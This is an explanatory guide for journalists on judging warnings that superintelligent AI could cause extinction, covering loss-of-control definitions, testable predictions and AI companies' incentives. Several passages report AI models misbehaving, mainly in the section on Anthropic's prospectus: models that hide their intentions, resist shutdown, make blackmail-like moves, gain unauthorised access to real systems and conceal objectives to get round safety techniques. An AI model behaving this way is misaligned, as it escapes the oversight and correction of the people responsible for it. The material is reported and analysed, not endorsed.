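# How journalists should evaluate claims that superintelligent AI could destroy the world

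## What the warnings say and how to break one into checkable parts

Superintelligence means AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built it yet, but several companies are openly trying to. Some of the researchers who helped create modern AI think it could end human life. They call this an existential risk, a term that covers human extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that no one could ever overturn. Other, equally distinguished researchers think the idea is mistaken or too remote to deserve the attention it gets. A reporter on deadline cannot settle that dispute, but can identify the claims in a particular warning and which of them anyone could check.

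Warnings about AI often mix two dangers, misuse and loss of control. In misuse, people use AI to cause harm, for example by making a deadlier virus with a chatbot's help. In loss of control, people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. This is hard because developers train the system by rewarding some outputs and penalising others, and it can learn aims they didn't intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey that over 100 experts helped to prepare, gives a small example. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

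The argument that AI could cause human extinction supposes that a far more capable system makes that kind of mistake. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, summarized the argument for a Canadian parliamentary committee. He said that developers know only approximately how to instil goals, and that a slight error could lead a superintelligent system to take the resources people need to survive and use them for its own purposes. The full argument has more steps, and people dispute each of them.

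People reject the conclusion for different reasons. Some think AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, argues that a machine will have no urge to preserve itself unless someone programs one in. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a think-tank commentary, accepts that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks but argues that more urgent harms should come first. That is a view about priorities, so it would be inaccurate to report it as an expert dismissal of extinction risk.

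### Where the claim comes from

The idea is much older than the companies that now repeat it. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. The statistician I. J. Good gave the version that writers still quote in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, and the "intelligence explosion" that followed would leave human intelligence far behind.

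Good's paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so it was hardly a prophecy of doom. Its famous passage ends with the condition that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote the passage almost always leave out both the opening claim and the condition. Good's former assistant also told Barrat that Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. Leaving out conditions is still the most common way this claim changes between speaker and reader.

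In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his book *Superintelligence* that a superintelligent AI would be difficult to control, could take over the world to accomplish its goals, and might hide its intentions until people could no longer stop it. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so these companies did not invent the danger to sell their products, whatever use they make of it now. The age of the idea is not evidence for or against it.

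The *Statement on AI Risk*, from the San Francisco nonprofit Center for AI Safety, reached front pages in May 2023. Krueger initiated the statement, which is a single sentence of 22 words: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global ..." Kevin Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signatories, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

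### Six questions for any warning

A warning may run to one sentence or to a whole book. Either way, a reporter can take it apart with the same questions.

- What outcome? Everyone dead, a great many dead, or people alive but no longer in charge of anything important?
- By what mechanism? Who or what does the harm, and through which steps? The answer should at least separate misuse from loss of control.
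- By when? The date on which a new kind of AI arrives is one thing and the date of the disaster another. Get both.
- How likely, and over what period? "Could" is not an answer.
- Under what conditions? If governments do nothing? If companies go on using present methods?
- On what basis? An experiment, a trend, a chain of reasoning, a poll of colleagues, a hunch?

Journalists should take particular care with the conditions in a warning. When the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked the alignment researcher Nate Soares whether superhuman AI would kill everyone, Soares said that building it soon would be "a death sentence" if people used "anything remotely like modern methods" and understood AI no better than they do today. Without these conditions, readers would think he was making the bigger claim that superintelligence would be fatal no matter how or when it was built.

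The same questions apply to reassurance. Somebody who says that AI will never threaten humanity is also making a forecast, and needs to explain what would prevent the harm, for how long, and how they know. Few speakers on either side will answer all six questions. Journalists should report a missing answer, though it does not show bad faith.

### Words that people swap

The outcome is the easiest part of a warning to misreport, because people use "catastrophe", "doom", "loss of control" and "extinction" as if they were synonyms. A catastrophe can kill millions and leave billions alive. "Doom" has no fixed meaning; some people use it to mean extinction, and others include a future in which humans survive without power. Loss of control may or may not kill anyone.

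The term "loss of control" also covers a wide range of outcomes. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for an agreed definition and found none. They then sorted the scenarios in the literature by how severe the harm would be and how hard it would be for people to interrupt. "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded loss of control" does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. They reserve "strict loss of control" for the most severe and permanent events, such as human extinction.

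Other definitions fall along that range. The definition in a bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". *Signals in the Noise* (2026) observes that, by the loosest usage, a chatbot that gets round a guardrail is technically a case of loss of control. Bengio and colleagues, by contrast, apply the term only where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", and they explicitly separate it from the unwanted outputs of present-day systems. Even in this stricter sense, loss of control does not necessarily mean extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that a permanent loss of control could also leave humanity alive and marginalised.

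So "researchers report loss of control" might describe an agent that deleted the wrong folder, or it might describe human extinction. Stix and colleagues worry about "crying wolf", because people who keep hearing the term applied to small failures may come to see the large one as fantasy.

People can lose control of AI even if it never resists them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes active scenarios, in which a system works around or against human oversight, from passive ones, in which people hand over important decisions because competitors are doing so or because they trust the system's judgement. These make very different stories, and a source who says "we will lose control" may mean either.

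Warnings are sometimes worded for diplomatic reasons. The organisers of a later appeal for international "red lines" on AI considered mentioning extinction but decided against it, because the word would have kept most heads of state from signing. They referred instead to the loss of meaningful human control, which they regarded as the precursor to most of the worst outcomes, including extinction. A reporter who called the appeal an extinction warning would be attributing to the signatories a word the organisers had left out to get their signatures.

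Some headlines also moved the risk from the future to the present. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) located it in "advanced, future AI systems", but the headline on Roose's article and Engadget's *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war* both used the present tense. A reader who had just tried ChatGPT could easily have taken ChatGPT to be the danger. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), Lazar, Howard and Narayanan argued that if the industry leaders who signed the statement believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once. They concluded that most signatories thought the danger was some way off.

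Any comparison between present and future AI systems needs a date, because the present systems keep changing. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. They were referring to the models of early 2026, and companies have since released considerably more capable ones.

### The 2023 statement, question by question

Krueger's testimony came after the statement and makes a useful comparison, since the same person stood behind both.

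| Question | The 2023 statement | Krueger's testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Extinction | Extinction; failing that, AI replaces people throughout society |
| Mechanism | None | A superintelligent system with slightly wrong goals takes the resources people need |
| Date | None | Superintelligence in about five years; no date for extinction |
| Likelihood | None | No number; the level of risk is "unacceptable" |
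| Conditions | None | Nobody intervenes, and companies build with present methods |
| Basis | The standing of the signatories | Reasoning about how developers train and test AI |

The testimony gives a reporter much more to work with, but it is also easier to misreport. The headline "Professor gives humanity five years", for example, would turn a forecast about technology into a prediction of when humanity will die out.

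Besides naming an outcome, the statement makes reducing this risk a priority, on the same list as work on pandemics and nuclear war. It does not claim that AI is as likely as nuclear war to kill people, or that it would kill as many. The Center's own press release blurred this distinction with a headline that put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", and Engadget did the same with "on par with".

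The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the statement because he believed AI belonged in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons and deserved similar effort. A few days after its release, he explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction, and admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction". The number of signatures is therefore an unreliable measure of how many people expect, or even fear, the same thing.

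The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told Roose that the statement was kept short to unite experts who might disagree about the specific risks or the remedies, and that a long menu of proposals "dilutes the message". The Center wrote in the preamble that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to make widely known how many experts shared that concern. Krueger also told the committee that the subject had been taboo for years and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. A short statement suited the Center's purpose because each added detail would have lost signatories.

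It would also have told readers what the signatories were worried about. Roose remarked in the same article that researchers "sometimes stop short of explaining how that would happen". Lazar and colleagues objected that "risk from AI" suggests a rogue machine, when a "rogue human" with AI's help would be far more likely to do the same harm, and much sooner. Hendrycks did describe mechanisms in an email to CBS MoneyWatch. Dan Bova reported in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* that they included using AI to create bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics, which is misuse. The distinction between misuse and a rogue system matters because checks on who can order synthetic DNA might stop a bioweapon but would do little about a system that resists shutdown.

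The objection is a good one, though it applies more to how to use the statement than to whether anyone should have signed it. The statement is evidence that many prominent people in AI were willing to publicly endorse this concern in May 2023, but it is almost no evidence about what will happen, or how.

### Asking for predictions that can fail

A claim is testable if some observation, by some date, would count against it. "AI will eventually destroy us" fails this test because it has no date, and "AI could destroy us" fails because it is compatible with any course of events. Predictions of extinction are especially hard to test because nobody would be left to record that they had come true, and until then their defenders can always say that the time has not yet come.

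Parts of the argument make testing even harder. If Bostrom is right that a superintelligence might conceal its aims, then good behaviour is weak evidence of safety. Krueger told the committee that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Both may well be right, but someone who takes any behaviour, good or bad, as confirming the danger has stopped making predictions. Journalists can ask such a source what result would lower their estimate. A source who has thought about it will usually have an answer. It might be that models behave the same way whether or not they have signs that they are being watched, which researchers can test.

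Good's 1965 paper did better in this respect. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, and Boys Who Cried AI, a website that records such forecasts, lists this one as closed and incorrect. The miss counts against Good's timing, but not against the conditional claim that such a machine, once it exists, could design better ones. Likewise, rapid progress towards superintelligence supports predictions of rapid progress, but does not by itself show that superintelligence would kill anyone.

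When a claim can't be tested, a reporter can ask for a narrower, more immediate one. Bengio and colleagues name three factors that would allow a severe loss of control: AI systems have the ability to undermine human control, they have a propensity to use it, and they are deployed in a way that gives them the opportunity. A reporter can get a dated prediction or a fact about each.

On ability, the report found in February 2026 that models could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves to new hardware, such as passing the identity checks for renting cloud computers. Journalists can ask by what month a model will complete every step in a test run by an outside body. They can also ask how long a task an agent will be able to finish alone a year from now, and at what success rate. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

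*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) suggests tracking propensities such as resistance to shutdown. A useful prediction would give the share of runs in which a model resists shutdown when nobody has told it to protect its task.

Reporters can check opportunity without relying on a forecast. They can ask a company or ministry whether it lets its AI agents move money, run code and open accounts without a person's approval, and whether it will expand those permissions next year.

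A source who gets several of these right has earned some trust about the technology, but that isn't enough to trust their claims about extinction. Bengio and colleagues concede that the evidence is still insufficient to determine whether the abilities and tendencies of today's AI would grow into a loss of control.

Optimists also make smaller predictions. Schneier quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expects merely annoying machines long before belligerent ones. Schneier adds that new security risks will be visible well before they arrive. Journalists can ask what the annoying stage would look like and whether it has begun. An alarmed researcher may cite an incident as a sign of what is coming, while a calm one cites the same incident as proof that warning signs come early. They probably disagree about what happens next, so journalists should record what each of them predicts, with a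 date.

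## What AI companies gain and lose by warning of extinction

Many of the people who warn about superintelligence run companies that are trying to build it, so their warnings may be a sales technique. A reporter can test that suspicion. Anyone who raises it should be able to explain how the company profits from frightening people and give evidence that it does. Warnings can also cost a company money, so a reporter has to consider the losses as well as the gains.

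### How a warning could pay

Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that the warnings are a form of advertising. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, points out that AI is extremely expensive and that investors need a reason to keep funding it. Warning that AI could end civilisation implies that it is powerful enough to handle office tasks such as email. Serazio allows that the risks may be real, but says the warnings are still part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not".

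This argument is about the warnings' effects, so it could be true even if every speaker is sincere. Evidence for it would have to come from buyers and investors, such as a pitch to investors that uses the danger as a selling point, or customers who report that the warnings persuaded them. Serazio's own research gives the idea limited support. In more than seventy television commercials for AI, Serazio found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. If fear sold chatbots to the public, one would expect some of it in the advertisements.

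Investors and business customers may respond differently. Ortutay (2026) writes in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that AI's enormous risk and enormous potential are together, in some ways, Anthropic's main selling point, and that the company courts businesses by emphasising safety. This pitch is more plausible than fear alone, because the company warning of the danger also offers the careful version of the product.

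Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and the price rose 17% on the first day, according to *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (Direct Message News, 2026). The company had warned those investors about existential risk. The sale shows that the warning did not deter enough buyers to make the offering fail, but it does not show that the warning attracted any. Some buyers may have been impressed by the danger, and others may not have read the warning.

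Competitors make the advertising argument too. According to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, OpenAI's chief executive made that accusation on a podcast after Anthropic described its Mythos model as exceptionally good at breaking through cyber defences. Altman sells a rival product, so he has his own motive for making the accusation. A reporter can learn more by checking whether outside testers have confirmed what Mythos can do. If they have, Anthropic's description was accurate, whether or not it also helped sales.

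Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts and repeats a technology seller's exaggerated claims about its power. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* links the term to an example from the writer Cory Doctorow, in which Meta's chief executive tells investors that the company is developing extraordinarily effective ways to make people buy things, and critics who then attack Meta for controlling people's minds give that sales pitch free publicity. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode with Vinsel, applies the idea to warnings of AI doom.

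Criti-hype is a useful idea because it describes what critics and journalists do, so reporters can apply it without guessing at a company's motives. Before describing an alarming ability, a reporter can ask whether anyone other than the company selling it has measured it. If nobody has, the story should attribute the claim to the company. If independent testers have found the ability, repeating the claim is no longer criti-hype, even if it benefits the company. This check works only on claims about present systems that people use to support a warning, because nobody can measure a superintelligence that does not exist.

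Warnings might also help with hiring. Researchers who fear superintelligence may prefer to work for a company that takes the fear seriously, even if another company offers better pay. Recruiters' messages, job advertisements and the reasons people give for accepting or refusing offers would show whether this happens. But a company that gives warnings can also lose employees, and some have resigned because they thought their employers were not acting on the danger.

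Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control. According to the regulatory-capture argument, large AI companies exaggerate the danger so that governments will demand licences and safety tests that smaller competitors cannot afford. To confirm this, a reporter would need to find the rules a company has asked for, work out who would bear the cost, and see whether the company still wants them once they apply to its own products.

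Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note in *AI going rogue?* that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft the bill, and that it would have required safety tests and made large companies legally liable. The companies' opposition is evidence against the simple version of this argument, in which they want heavy regulation to crush their competitors. A subtler version fits the facts better, in which a company may talk about the danger to get invited into policy discussions, then argue for voluntary rules or for rules it has written itself.

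*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) argues that the industry uses future dangers to draw attention away from present ones. Kayser-Bril, of the campaigning organisation AlgorithmWatch, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. AI executives, on this account, do the reverse and talk about harms that have not happened yet. In 2023, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act with discrimination and deepfakes in mind. That September, the president of the European Commission repeated the warning about extinction and, moments later, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. She later pushed to weaken much of the Act.

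The sequence is suggestive, but it does not show that one event caused another. Kayser-Bril doubts that there was a secret plan and thinks it more likely that executives saw how well the story worked and kept telling it. Documents in which lobbyists used extinction as a reason to drop a rule on discrimination would be much stronger evidence, as would a count of the hours legislators spent on each subject before and after the warnings. Bareis and colleagues, who reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, also say that this literature hampers the regulation of current harms. Their review is better evidence for their other complaint, that many of the papers' claims are bold and unsubstantiated. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found in an experiment that reading about extinction did not make members of the public worry less about present harms.

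### How a warning could cost

A company that says its industry might kill everyone gives people a reason to dislike it. Anthropic told investors that a serious safety incident at any leading AI company could cause a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses", as Ortutay reported. To show that warnings themselves harm companies in this way, a reporter would want polls that asked the same question before and after a prominent warning, or customers who said they left because of one. Local opposition to data centres is poor evidence, because the objections Anthropic lists in its filing are about the environment, land, water and electricity.

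Legislators and lawyers can also use a company's warnings against it. A senator can quote a chief executive's words in support of a bill the company opposes, which the hearing record will show. Anyone who sues after an accident can quote them as proof that the company knew of the danger. Evidence that the warnings hurt the company would be court papers that use its statements against it, or insurers that raise their prices or refuse cover because of them. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

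Nobody has added up these gains and losses, and they probably differ between companies. A start-up that needs money for technology it has not yet built may gain from sounding world-changing, while an established company with billions of ordinary customers may have more to lose. It therefore helps to consider both the company and the year, because a warning that helped a company raise money in 2021 may harm it once it has to answer to shareholders and regulators.

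### A motive does not settle whether the claim is true

Defenders of the warnings have three main replies. One is that the fears are older than the companies, although a company can still exploit a fear it did not invent. Krueger pointed to the age of the fears when he told the Canadian committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that it was "demonstrably false" to call them a corporate publicity stunt. He accepted that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to hype their products, but thought they were mainly frightened of what they were about to build and wanted someone to step in and stop the race.

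Another reply is that a motive has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that the danger is equally real or unreal whether or not it is profitable to discuss. To find out whether it is real, people have to study the technology and the arguments about it. This reply holds for arguments, because anyone can check the reasoning without trusting the person who offers it.

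When an executive says that unpublished internal tests have revealed something terrifying, the public has only the executive's word, so the executive's interests matter a great deal. A reporter can separate the parts of a warning that outsiders can check from the parts they have to take on trust, and question motive only for the second group. It helps to separate them even when the person giving the warning has nothing to gain, because that person may be honest and still be wrong.

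The remaining reply is that most of the technology industry plays down the danger. The journalist Garrison Lovely tested this in late 2024, when nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, by comparing what executives had said. He reasoned that if talk of extinction served these companies' interests, their leaders should have been spreading it. Of the people then running them, only Elon Musk had explicitly called AI an existential risk. Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called the fear overhyped, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called it "more hysterical" than valid, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had said he was not at all worried about human-level AI arriving. Lovely also noticed that Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had begun to sound more cheerful as their companies grew.

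Lovely's comparison is good evidence against an industry-wide plot to frighten people, but weaker evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic, whose businesses in 2024 depended far more on what AI might become than Apple's or Amazon's did.

By the autumn of 2026, the leaders of the companies that train the most capable AI models sounded more alarmed than they had two years earlier. In September, Ortutay reported, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. In November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

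Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who sells the chips most of these companies depend on, has kept reassuring people about AI. In 2023 he compared it to a microwave oven. In January 2026 he complained on the podcast *No Priors* that respected people had done a lot of damage with stories about the end of the world and were scaring off investment that would make AI safer. Huang may be right, but a slowdown in AI would hurt Nvidia badly, so his reassurance needs the same scrutiny as Amodei's alarm.

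Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, is harder to classify as an alarmist or an optimist. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (December 2026) reports that he called efforts to protect the welfare of AI models "very dangerous". He argues that if developers teach models that their welfare matters, the models will become very hard to control. He was both criticising a competitor and warning about loss of control.

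### Working out whether a speaker believes it

Economists use the term "costly signal" for a statement or act that would do serious harm to the interests of someone who did not believe it, and so is evidence of sincerity.

Suppose the head of a fictional company, Larkfield AI, tells an interviewer that superintelligence could kill everyone. A reporter who knows nothing else about her starts from even odds that she believes it. Among 200 executives in her position, then, 100 would believe the warning and 100 would not. Perhaps 80 of the believers would give it in an interview, and so would 60 of the unbelievers, because it makes their company sound important and does them no harm. Of the 140 who give the warning, 80 mean it, or 57%, so the interview makes the reporter only slightly more confident that she believes it.

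Now suppose Larkfield's head holds back a profitable product for six months because she thinks it is unsafe. Perhaps 40 of the 100 believers would do that, and 10 of the unbelievers. Of the 50 who hold the product back, 40 are believers, or 80%.

What matters in each case is how much likelier a believer is than an unbeliever to behave in that way. For the interview the ratio is 80 to 60, or 1.33, and for the delay it is 40 to 10, or 4. To get the new odds, multiply the old odds by the ratio:

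odds of belief afterwards = odds of belief before × (chance that a believer does it ÷ chance that an unbeliever does it)

The result also depends on the starting estimate. A reporter who first put the chance that she believed the warning at only 20% would raise it to 25% after the interview and to 50% after the delay.

The calculation also works when somebody fails to act. In the example, 60 believers and 90 unbelievers would not hold the product back, so an executive who releases it on time has a 40% chance of being a believer. Kayser-Bril uses this kind of evidence, pointing out that some executives called for a pause on new language models in March 2023 but none of them paused. Krueger gave the committee a reason why such evidence might count for less, which is that many people in the industry think somebody else will build the technology if they don't. If most believers reason like that,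 they will behave much like unbelievers, and a reporter can infer little about anyone's beliefs from a failure to stop.

The invented figures have no authority, and a reporter who uses the method should be able to defend the ones they choose. The best way to do this is to list every reason someone who doesn't believe the warning might have for the same act. If there are several good reasons, the ratio is close to 1. Repetition adds very little evidence, since someone who will say something in one interview for publicity will also say it in others.

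All of this measures whether speakers are sincere, not whether they are right. The 80% is the chance that Larkfield's head believes her warning, and it has no bearing on how likely AI is to kill anyone. I. J. Good was presumably sincere when he forecast an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the twentieth century, but none was built by then. Someone can also repeat a correct warning without believing it.

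### Anthropic's share prospectus

Before Anthropic's share sale, The State of AI, a small website, observed that existential risk had been an "unusually cheap thing" for the company to discuss because it set Anthropic apart from its competitors. Statements in a share prospectus carry greater legal risk. A company that sells shares to the American public must first file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, and must list its risk factors, the dangers that could hurt an investment. Investors can sue the company, its directors and the banks that manage the sale if the prospectus contains a serious misstatement or leaves out something important.

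Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026. The sentence that made the news is more guarded than most of the coverage. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes it in full. Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI systems, without appropriate safeguards and oversight, could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It added that the danger was greatest if people misused or weaponised such systems, or let them operate with a high degree of autonomy.

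The sentence describes a loosely defined outcome and some conditions, and it covers both misuse and systems that act on their own. It gives no date or probability, and its basis is that people have raised concerns. ABC's summary under the headline was that Anthropic "says its products could pose" the risk, which turns a report of other people's concerns about advanced AI into the company's own statement about its products. Nolan's headline uses "human extinction" where the filing uses "existential risks", a broader term.

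Many reporters used the length of the risk section as a measure of the danger. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, and Ortutay give these figures:

| Company | Risk section |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 69,800 words; 93 of 335 pages |
| Quantinuum | 50,400 words |
| Meta | 15,600 words |
| SpaceX | 38 of more than 250 pages |

Anthropic's risk section is about four and a half times as long as Meta's, but very little of the difference can be about extinction, because the company also had to explain its unusual voting structure, its legal fight with the Pentagon, its reliance on a few large customers and its commitments to buy hundreds of billions of dollars of computing. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, needed 50,400 words for its risk section. Jay Ritter, a professor who studies share sales, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of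 risks* that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Counting particular words is no better a measure. Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, found "harm" or "harmful" 135 times in the document, but lawyers also use the word in phrases like "reputational harm".

People who read the section disagreed about its tone. Mills called its contents the wildest risk factors in the history of share sales. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that existential risk appears only briefly, and that the company treats the difficulty of controlling AI as an ordinary business problem. Both can be right, because Mills was comparing the document with other companies' filings, while Mowshowitz was comparing it with what Anthropic's own people say elsewhere. Mowshowitz's comparison is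 the more useful test of sincerity, because it shows what the company is prepared to say when a false statement could cost it money.

A prospectus is better evidence than an interview, but it is biased too. Lawyers have good reason to include remote dangers, because a company that has listed a danger can tell angry investors that it warned them, and it rarely suffers for listing one that never happens. A mention of existential risk therefore shows that Anthropic's lawyers thought it safer to include the risk than to leave it out. It does not show that the company's directors expect a catastrophe. Regulators did not check the claim either. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a notice that no regulatory body has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the contents.

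Anthropic's admissions about what had already happened are more informative. Mills reports that its models, like other companies', had shown behaviour resembling blackmail, including attempts to resist being shut down, and that four of them had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence of those four pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. It also wrote that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, sometimes by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline as a result. Courts have let investors sue companies that described a risk as hypothetical when it had already come about, so lawyers are careful about how they describe past events. Reporters reading a risk section should first follow up the sentences about events that have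 already happened.

A prospectus is also written for investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic's contains little about the risks to everyone else. Securities law requires companies to disclose only what could hurt the investment, so the prospectus presents even extinction as a possible risk to the share price. What other companies leave out may be as interesting. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic’s S-1*, expects OpenAI to sell shares next year, and its lawyers would then have to decide whether to include a similar warning.

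### Comparing words with conduct

A company's records, starting with those on lobbying, can show whether it acts as if it believes its warnings. Companies that lobby Congress must report each quarter how much they spent and which bills they lobbied on, but they do not have to disclose which side they took. A reporter therefore also needs to read the company's letters to legislators and its testimony. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, when he addressed Congress in 2023, he listed privacy, disinformation and economic effects among his concerns but left that threat out.

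Political donations are easier to interpret. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation. Brockman has helped fund Leading the Future, which opposes much of that regulation. Someone at Anthropic who didn't believe the extinction warnings might still have approved the donation in the hope of rules that suited the company, so reporters should next find out which rules the group supports and whom they would burden.

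Promises to spend money on safety are worth following up after a year or two. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to use a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then for research on controlling superintelligence. In May 2024 *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the work, that the research team never received close to that amount. The useful figures are how much a company promised, how much it delivered, and what share of its total spending the delivered amount was.

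A company that limits access to a model gives up revenue, which may be a sign that it believes its own warnings, but it may have other motives. Anthropic at first offered Mythos only to selected organisations, saying the model's hacking abilities were dangerous. A company might also lack the computing capacity to serve everyone, and Mills notes that Anthropic admitted underestimating how much it would need. Exclusive access is also good publicity. Reporters can ask what safeguard the company is waiting for, then check whether it had that safeguard when it released the model or had simply seen a competitor catch up.

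The clearest sacrifice an AI company made in 2026 concerned a danger other than extinction. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. As Nolan recounts, President Trump then said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic later prepared to sell shares in the same week that it urged the world to keep open the option of pausing AI development. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* cites a continuing sacrifice Anthropic had made for one of its safety positions as a reason not to call this hypocritical. The dispute with the government is good evidence that Anthropic will lose money over a principle. But that principle was about what people do with AI, so the dispute is much weaker evidence that the company would stop building a system it feared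 it could not control.

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. He also finds that the company's core business plan is for AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its competitors if that plan fails. Nolan quotes the company's warning that a misaligned model could undermine its research, including safety research, because its models do a growing share of that work. A company might sincerely believe both the plan and the warning, but a reporter can still ask what result would make it stop.

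On November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman of OpenAI proposed a series of agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, to set the limits. Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily game it.

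Making the proposal required little sacrifice, but following it would become expensive once a company reached a limit and held back a finished model. Kaplan gave away a little more by publishing figures that competitors can use. His technical objection may well be correct, but it also leaves Anthropic free of the limit for now. Reporters can ask both companies who would do the measuring, what would happen to a company that exceeded the limit, and whether either would accept a limit before the others had signed.

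Companies also have a legal reason to be careful about such agreements. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to coordinate efforts to slow down, according to CBS News' *Anthropic IPO mints new billionaires*. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that the suit relies on their leaders' public support for slowing development. If so, calling for a slowdown now carries some legal risk, which makes it slightly better evidence of sincerity than it used to be.

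The suit also gives companies an excuse for a lack of progress on safety. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. An executive who blames antitrust law should be able to name the step it forbids, since a company can delay its own model without its competitors' agreement.

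## The interests of former staff, campaigners, critics and newsrooms

Reporters who distrust a chief executive's warning often turn to a former employee, a campaigner or a professor. These sources also have interests, as does the newsroom that quotes them.

### What employees can afford to say

AI companies pay their staff partly in equity, meaning shares or the right to acquire them, and people who leave usually keep what they have already earned. A former employee who still holds shares loses money if a warning frightens investors, while one who now works for a competitor may gain from it. Either could be described as a "former OpenAI researcher", so reporters should ask sources whether they still hold equity and where they work now.

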